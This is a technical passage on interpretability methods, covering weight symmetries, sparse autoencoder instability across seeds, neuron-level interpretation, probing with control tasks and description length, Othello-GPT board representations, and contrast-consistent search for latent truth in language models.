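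When a network has no non-linear function between its layers, every invertible matrix gives a symmetry. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) considers such a network, with hidden layer Z = uX and output Y = vZ. For any invertible matrix r, replacing u with ru and v with vr⁻¹ changes the hidden layer to rZ but leaves the output the same, because vr⁻¹ruX = vuX. The essay argues that if real networks have anything like this freedom, researchers shouldn't read single units as standing for single things. Unit 37 might represent Nonna Anna's face in one network, while no single unit represents it in an equivalent network.

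### A network with two hidden units

Part of the hand-built matching network shows how much of this freedom survives a non-linear function. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2

The output is the absolute difference between x1 and x2. The function max(0, z), called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, so h1 measures how far x1 exceeds x2 and h2 measures how far x2 exceeds x1. We can also describe the same hidden layer using the sum s = h1 + h2 and the difference d = h2 − h1. This change of coordinates rotates the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them.

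| Input | h1 | h2 | s | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| (2, 5) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label "distance" describes s exactly, and "x2 minus x1" describes d. The labels on h1 and h2 are just as accurate, and we can recover those neurons' values with h1 = (s − d)/2 and h2 = (s + d)/2. As long as the weights don't change, the two descriptions can't conflict.

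Rewriting the weights is more restrictive. Swapping the two hidden neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes only the order in which they are listed. Rescaling a neuron also leaves the output unchanged. If we double the incoming weights of the first neuron and halve its outgoing weight, the input (5, 2) gives h1 = 6, which contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3 to the output, as before. We can multiply the incoming weights by any positive factor c and divide the outgoing weight by c, because max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z).

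Suppose we try to make the two neurons hold s and d by applying the change of axes to the incoming weights and undoing it in the outgoing ones. For the input (5, 2), the original neurons receive 3 and −3 before the ReLU. The new first neuron receives their sum, 0, and the new second neuron receives −3 − 3 = −6, so both hold 0 after the ReLU. With the adjusted output weights, the output depends only on the first neuron, so it is 0 instead of 3. The first neuron receives 0 on every input, so the rewritten network always outputs 0.

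The rotation fails because ReLU acts on each number separately. Applying it before the sum gives max(0, 3) + max(0, −3) = 3, while applying it afterwards gives max(0, 3 − 3) = 0. An invertible matrix gives the same result before or after a ReLU only if it does nothing more than reorder the neurons and multiply them by positive factors. Other non-linear functions allow other changes. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), for example, reversing the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. A high activation then means what a low one meant before, so this change to the weights produces the value swap described in the previous section.

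### What a privileged basis guarantees

A layer has a privileged basis when the architecture singles out certain coordinates, as ReLU singles out individual neurons. In the blog post *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, surajsrinivas considers this "accidental structure" and a poor foundation for interpretation. A complicated invertible transformation could scramble the features without changing what the model does, so the post recommends training with constraints that make the internals less arbitrary.

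The two-unit network suggests the narrower conclusion that a scrambled layer preserves the function only if the rest of the network can unscramble it. The existing layers often can't. Neurons therefore have a special status because of how the network computes. With the non-linear alignment maps discussed later under interventions, the researcher does the unscrambling instead.

A single neuron can still respond to more than one feature. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can represent features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. If s and d are the features of interest in the two-unit network, each neuron responds to both, even though there are only two features and two neurons. The next layer can also read along a direction that doesn't line up with a neuron, as the output weights here do with s.

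### Which labels survive

A label for a direction can remain accurate when the coordinates change, as long as the direction is rewritten in the new coordinates. Suppose a researcher has labelled s "distance", and the rescaling above then doubles h1, so that the first neuron holds h1′ = 2h1. The formula for s changes from h1 + h2 to h1′/2 + h2, which has the same value, so the label is as accurate as before.

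A label based on cosine similarity is less reliable. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the original network, the directions (1, 1) for s and (−1, 1) for d are perpendicular, so a researcher might call them unrelated. After the rescaling they are (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.6, even though the outputs and the quantities that the two directions measure haven't changed.

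Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have further symmetries. In an attention head, which lets the model use information from earlier words, one word has a list of numbers called a query, q, and another has a list called a key, k. The head scores the pair by q · k, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For any invertible matrix M, replacing q with Mᵀq and k with M⁻¹k leaves the score unchanged, because qᵀMM⁻¹k = qᵀk. A label for the third number of a query, for example, therefore describes an arbitrary coordinate, while a claim about which pairs of words score highly is unaffected. Rotary position encoding, a common way of encoding word positions, rotates q and k before the comparison, which rules out most choices of M.

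The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Let Q be a rotation. If we multiply everything that layers write to the stream by Q, and apply Q⁻¹ whenever a layer reads from it, each layer receives its old input, because Qa + Qb = Q(a + b). An arbitrary invertible matrix won't do, because transformers usually normalise the stream by its length before a layer reads it, and only rotations and reflections preserve every length. (Some versions also subtract an average or rescale each number, and those steps have to move into the neighbouring weights first.)

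| Change to the weights | Label on one coordinate | Label on a direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering hidden neurons | moves to the new position | survives | unchanged |
| Rescaling a ReLU neuron | survives, except for claims about size | survives after conversion | can change |
| Inserting M between queries and keys | usually fails | survives after conversion | can change |
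| Rotating the residual stream | usually fails | survives after conversion | unchanged |

By this reasoning, no coordinate of the residual stream should matter more than any other. Caples and Neuhaus observe that in practice the coordinates vary widely in scale. Earlier work at Anthropic ruled out several other causes and so attributed this variation to Adam, a standard training algorithm that sets the size of each weight's updates separately. Rotating the stream preserves a network's outputs but changes the updates Adam makes during training, so some coordinates can become special even though nothing in the architecture distinguishes them.

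### What the outputs leave open

The last step of a language model has the same kind of symmetry as queries and keys. The model scores each word y in its vocabulary by λ(x) · γ(y), where λ(x) is its final activation on the text x and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ(x) leaves the scores unchanged.

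*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) concludes that a model's outputs do not determine the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. Two word vectors may be perpendicular in one version of the model and nearly parallel in another that makes the same predictions. The paper therefore chooses an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can. In practice, it measures the similarity of two directions u and v as uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If A changes the word vectors, u and v become Au and Av, C becomes ACAᵀ, and the changes cancel, so the measure doesn't depend on the version of the model. But the model's predictions alone can't confirm the assumption that independent concepts should be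 perpendicular.

The same equation also limits how much two models can differ. If two models with final activations of the same size n assign the same probability to every word after every text, then λ(x) · (γ(y) − γ(y0)) must be equal in both for any word y and reference word y0, because it is the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities. If the difference vectors of some n words are linearly independent in both models, stacking them as the rows of matrices L and L′ gives Lλ(x) = L′λ′(x). Therefore λ(x) = L⁻¹L′λ′(x), so the same matrix, L⁻¹L′, converts the second model's final activations into the first's on every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) prove a general version of this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*.

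Labels on directions therefore carry over between the two models. If a direction in one model measures whether the subject is plural, some direction in the other measures the same thing. The theorem doesn't guarantee that individual coordinates or angles match. It covers only the final activations and requires identical probabilities, which separately trained models don't produce.

### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

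Researchers can narrow the choice of coordinates by looking for sparse ones, in which few numbers are non-zero at a time. In the two-unit network, this favours the neurons over s and d, because the activation on (5, 2) has one non-zero number in the neuron coordinates and two in s and d.

Sparse autoencoders apply this idea to large models. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ is a non-linear function that leaves most of them at 0. The decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and the directions usually far outnumber the layer's dimensions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few non-zero coefficients. If the activations had only one good sparse description, training the autoencoder twice should give the same dictionary.

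Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Because the order of features is arbitrary, they paired features across the two autoencoders to maximise average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 per cent of features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one.

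Some of the unshared features are easy to describe. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would be active. The most similar feature in the other dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.10, responds to small groups of characters inside longer words. A clear description therefore doesn't show that a feature belongs to the only correct way of dividing up the activations. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

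How serious this is depends on which features differ between the dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and measured how often each feature reappeared in other runs. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much higher than 42 per cent partly because the dictionary was smaller and the matching rule looser. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments in 38.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

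The unstable features lie in a similar region of activation space in every run, but their individual directions differ. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that seed dependence often comes from choosing different coordinates for the same region. This fits the evidence, but the region is large, with an effective dimension of roughly 60 per cent of the layer's width, so we can infer little about what any one direction means from the fact that two dictionaries share the region.

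*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests why several dictionaries might be equally good. Some concepts may lie along a curve or surface instead of a single direction. If a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, for example, one dictionary might cover the circle with seven directions and another with five. Both would describe it well, but a researcher who looked at only one direction might miss the circle or invent a meaning for a small piece of it.

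Part of the variation also comes from the way autoencoders compute their coefficients. A standard encoder estimates all of them in a single pass. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead solves a small optimisation problem for each activation before every update of the dictionary. The paper tests this on artificial data, where the true directions are known. A common type of autoencoder recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.982 when there were 3,072 of them, but only 0.181 when there were 12,288. The new method recovered them almost perfectly in all 16 settings. On activations from real vision and language models, its dictionaries agreed across seeds 17.6 per cent better than the average of six existing methods.

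So low agreement between seeds isn't proof that the activations lack a best sparse description. In the artificial data, methods that gave more consistent results across seeds also tended to be more accurate (the correlation was 0.90 for dictionaries). But real models have no true dictionary to check against, and a method can be consistently wrong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the coefficients are nearly unique if the dictionary approximately preserves the lengths of sparse combinations. This condition prevents two different combinations from producing almost the same activation. The theorem is about reconstructing activations and doesn't establish whether later layers use the same directions.

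### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if a method gave the same dictionary every time, the researcher would still have to choose the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). They tested completeness by adding features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones, with sizes ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Some of the added features improved reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already contained, so they could only replace existing features.

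Researchers tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. A feature for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The first dictionary had combined these parts into one feature, while smaller dictionaries had separate features for similar parts.

The preference for sparse descriptions encourages dictionaries to combine several features into one. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary of nine, one for each coloured shape, uses only one. Both reconstruct the activation, and the larger dictionary gives a sparser description, but it has no separate feature for blue. Training with more seeds might not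 help, because every run could learn the same nine features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### The return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than it has neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped propose that explanation but rejects it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from generalisation. In one example, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later started responding to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where the two letters are never adjacent.

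In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shapes. A broad enough label can cover any two unrelated things, so the evidence for this one has to come from other pictures. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may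 not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. The label "cat or car" predicts none of these responses, so the new label is better supported.

The audits of language models are harder to judge. Hindustan Times reports that about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL now appear to have one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement, because both the models and the standards changed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

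A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, relies more on measured effects. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This result answers part of the worry about weak activations, at least for ordinary text, although an average can still hide rare cases in which they matter. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other parts of the network were involved. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

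Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's programme for visiting researchers, studied what neurons output. A neuron in a transformer multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In the companion post, *Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same in most of those layers.

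One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but its effect is the same in both cases. The 1 per cent figure is therefore compatible with neurons that respond to very different texts. It concerns what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, whereas Cammarata's 90 per cent concerns whether a neuron has the same function every time it activates.

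Neurons have two advantages over learned dictionaries. The non-linear function acts on them directly, which rules out the rotation that *Symmetries of Neural Networks* raised as a concern, and a researcher can study them without training a second model whose results depend on a seed or a dictionary size. These are good reasons to start with neurons, but neurons aren't the right units for every question, because later layers can combine them freely. Nanda's example is a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a dangerous plan only when it fires together with a representation of socks. The two-unit network has a harmless version of the same problem. The labels on h1 and h2 are both exact, but the output depends on the sum of h1 and h2, and neither label mentions distance.

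## Assigning meanings with probes

In probing, the researcher starts with a label, such as "noun", and trains a small model, the probe, to predict it from the network's activations. With neurons and sparse autoencoders, researchers instead pick out a feature first and then look for a label.

To build a probe for parts of speech, a researcher runs the network on sentences in which people have tagged every word and records the activation h at each word. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b). Each row of the matrix A is a direction that gives a score for one tag, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁h)). Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct tags more probable, without changing the network's weights. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences. *Designing and Interpreting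 Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports results for ELMo, an early language model, with a set of 45 tags. The linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time and the nonlinear one 97.3 per cent.

High accuracy shows that a probe can predict the tag from the activations, but not that the network computes the tag or that later layers use it.

### When the probe does the work

In the hand-built matching network, the first hidden layer shows whether each pair differs (p and q), but the network doesn't compute whether the two relations agree until the next layer.

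No linear probe on the first layer can detect whether p and q agree. Its score would have to be above some cutoff when exactly one pair differs, and below it when neither or both do. But the contributions of the two pairs add up, so if each difference alone pushes the score over the cutoff, both together push it further over. A nonlinear probe with the hidden units max(0, p − q) and max(0, q − p) classifies every case correctly. However, it repeats the computation of the network's second layer, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show where the network makes the comparison.

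Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this worry into a general argument. Let S be a sentence, R the activations it produces and T the property of interest. Processing can lose information but can't create it, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). Now suppose that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is very likely when activations are long lists of real numbers. Then S can in principle be computed from R, so by the same rule I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R). The activations therefore carry as much information about the property as the sentence does, however good or bad the network is. A perfect part-of-speech probe would measure how far a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about language.

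Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a probe's average error, measured in bits, gives a lower bound on the information in the activations. To estimate that information, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode grammar or the probe has merely learned the task.

They tried this with BERT, a language model from Google, in eleven languages. For comparison they used fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits, which fastText reduced to 0.39 and BERT to 0.23. BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT was ahead in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty. In theory BERT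 can never do worse than fastText, because the word can be recovered from BERT's activations. In practice it sometimes did worse, which shows that real probes fall short of perfect ones.

The proof is sound, but few researchers who use probes want to know the total amount of information. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare a document with an encrypted copy. Both carry the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the original. They conclude that probes should measure usable information, which depends on what the reader can compute. The definition of usable information replaces the uncertainty H(T | R) with the lowest average error that any probe in a chosen family can reach. If the family contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary information. If the family contains only linear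 probes, processing can increase usable information. In the matching network, with all sixteen inputs equally likely, the usable information about whether the relations agree rises from 0 bits in the first hidden layer to 1 bit in the second.

The choice of probe family is then part of the researcher's claim. Linear probes are a reasonable default because the next layer of a network also begins by taking weighted sums, so a single neuron in that layer could read any property that a linear probe can.

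### Control tasks and description length

Hewitt and Liang test how much a probe can learn by itself. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict the tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
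|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe could learn almost any tagging of the vocabulary, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the probes hardly affected accuracy on the real task but greatly reduced it on the random one. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably help.

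A linear probe was also slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe guesses the part-of-speech tag from the word. Conditional probing tests this by also giving the probe the word's context-free vector and measuring only what the layer adds. The first layer's lead for coarse parts of speech then fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02.

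The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got such names right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. If so, its label matched no combination that ELMo had made. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe was more accurate overall, so the simpler probe must mislead more often. But overall accuracy measures how well a probe tags English words, not whether its tags match what ELMo had combined, which was Hewitt and Liang's concern.

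Their objection to the control task is stronger. A lookup table could solve the task, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode a random tag. By the argument from information, they do encode it, because the tag depends only on the word. A control task can show that one tagging is easier to read than another, but not that the activations encode only one of them.

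*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, measures the effort directly, as the length of the message needed to send the correct tags to someone who already has the activations. The message has to describe the probe and supply whatever information the probe's predictions leave out. A probe that memorises thousands of words needs a long description, so it scores badly even if it makes few errors. Voita and Titov tested this measure on a type of nonlinear probe that Hewitt and Liang had found unselective, and reported that it gives sensible results without the careful tuning that selectivity requires.

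*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. This inference can fail when two labels usually agree. For example, a probe for plural subjects might actually detect a final *s*. It would do well on plurals and badly on random tags, so it would be highly selective but have the wrong label.

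A control is more informative when it tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

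### Removing what the probe found

Even a well-controlled probe may find something the network doesn't use. One test is to delete the direction the probe uses and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

In the two-unit network, for example, which outputs the distance between its inputs, a linear probe can perfectly identify the larger input from the sign of d = h2 − h1. On the input (5, 2), the hidden layer is (3, 0). Removing the component along d leaves (1.5, 1.5), and the output is still 3. The same holds for every input, so the output does not depend on which input is larger, even though the hidden layer encodes it.

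Deleting s = h1 + h2 instead leaves (1.5, −1.5) and an output of 0. This confirms that the output depends on s, but the deletion doesn't remove all information about distance. A nonlinear probe could still read the distance perfectly, because it equals the absolute value of d. The deletion also produces a negative activation, which a ReLU neuron never has. In a deeper network, a change in behaviour might come from feeding this unnatural state to later layers.

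Removal also can't distinguish between labels that occur together, as Harding's argument about the keys feature showed. It is more useful for finding directions the network doesn't use than for working out what the other directions mean.

### The Othello board

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers proposed two competing labels for the same activations. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "F5 D6 C3". The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per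 cent of the time. The figure was 0.02 per cent when they left out all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network could not simply have memorised the games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error of the linear probes never fell below 20 per cent. About 47 per cent of squares are occupied, so a probe that identified the occupied squares but assigned their colours at random would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. The linear probes had therefore learned very little about colour. Nonlinear probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear way.

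In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility that the activations hold only the list of moves, and that the probe has learned the rules of Othello and works out the board itself. Li and colleagues had two kinds of evidence against this. First, nonlinear probes on an untrained copy of the network, which also preserves some information about the moves, were wrong at least 25 per cent of the time. Second, they adjusted the trained network's activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, and let the network continue. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach.

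Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and changed only the labels. They trained linear probes to predict "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" refers to the player whose turn it is.

| Probe and labels | Accuracy at the first point tested (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
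| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. To get from "mine" to "black", a probe has to check whether "this disc is mine" and "Black is to move" are both true or both false. This is an XNOR operation, which takes a nonlinear probe. So the nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found was probably in this conversion, which their probe carried out, and not in how the network stores the board.

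Nanda and colleagues also found a much simpler way to edit the board. Adding a multiple of the "mine" direction at each layer changed a disc's owner and left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left 0.02 errors per position.

### Is "mine" truer than "black"?

The editing experiments can't settle this, because on Black's turn, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" is the same as changing it from white to black. Both methods of editing work about equally well. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions without losing information, as with B1 and B2 and D1 and D2 in the circuit.

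The labels "black" and "mine" imply different behaviour over time. If a disc stays black for two moves, a feature for "black" should keep its value, while a feature for "mine" should switch. One linear probe trained with the "mine" labels was accurate on both players' turns, so the value along the direction it found does switch. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns might find the same direction, and its "black" label would fit on those turns but not on White's.

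Other evidence favours "mine". Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so the moves each head attends to switch between odd and even as the turn changes. The rules of Othello are the same for both players when discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", so a network that uses these labels needs to learn only one set of rules. "Mine" is therefore the more accurate label for the direction, not just the more convenient one. "Black" describes something that can be worked out from the direction and whose turn it is.

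Nanda and colleagues are more cautious and suggest that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. They imagine a model of gravity with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron can be described as a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. Neither description is more correct, because each value of one quantity corresponds to exactly one value of the other. "Mine" and "black" are different because the link between them depends on a third variable that changes during the game.

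Even the direction labelled "mine" might track the move count instead of the player, because Nanda and colleagues assign the label by whether a move is odd or even. After a player with no legal move has to pass, the move count no longer shows whose turn it is, so positions after a pass could distinguish the two interpretations.

The label also doesn't explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the first where the probes read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. The board still matters late in the game, because editing it at that stage reduces the errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

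*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes can read the board relative to the player, even in a single-layer network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar board features. Neither result shows that the same labels would work best for other kinds of network.

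### Searching for truth without labels

A researcher can check an Othello probe against the real board. It would be more useful to have a probe for which statements a language model represents as true, including on questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used a method called contrast-consistent search to try to find such a probe without using any correct answers.

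It starts from a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts. One ends in "Yes" (x⁺) and the other in "No" (x⁻). The method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. The probe p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b) then gives each text a number between 0 and 1, where φ(x) is the adjusted activation and σ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all questions of

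L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small only if one of the probabilities is near 0, which rules out assigning 0.5 to everything.

This formula doesn't indicate which end of the scale is "true". Replacing p with 1 − p everywhere, which for this probe means reversing the signs of θ and b, leaves the first term unchanged, because 1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻) and p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 have the same square. If the two probabilities add up to 1, the second term doesn't change either, because the replacement only exchanges their values. If they don't, the original loss is slightly asymmetric. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, while their replacements, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.02. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023)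 corrects this by including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum. This makes the symmetry exact, so both pairs give 0.02.

Burns and colleagues knew that "true" and "false" could be swapped. In their tests they tried both labellings and kept the more accurate one, which requires correct answers. They also describe a way to do without them. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should give a false statement. The side where the joint statement lands is the "false" side. This works in principle because swapping "true" and "false" turns "and" into its dual, "or", whereas negation is self-dual and stays the same.

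The probes did fairly well. Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, they were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe that had seen correct answers. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the question sets, so it had not just learned a quirk of the reviews. When a prompt began with absurd answers, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose from 82.1 to 83.8. (A prompt that began with correct answers had a similar effect, so this may not show that the model knew better than it answered.)

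### What else passes the test

Farquhar and colleagues prove that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. If h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first term [h − h]² = 0. The second term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. For example, h could record whether a film review is positive, whether someone called Alice thinks it is negative, or whether the prompt ends with the word "Shed" rather than "Banana", as half of the other prompts do.

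| What the probe tracks | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review's sentiment | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's opinion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whether the prompt ends with "Shed" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any rule, swapping p for 1 − p only on the questions where they disagree makes the probe follow the rule without changing the total corrected loss. This is the same value swap as before, applied to individual questions.

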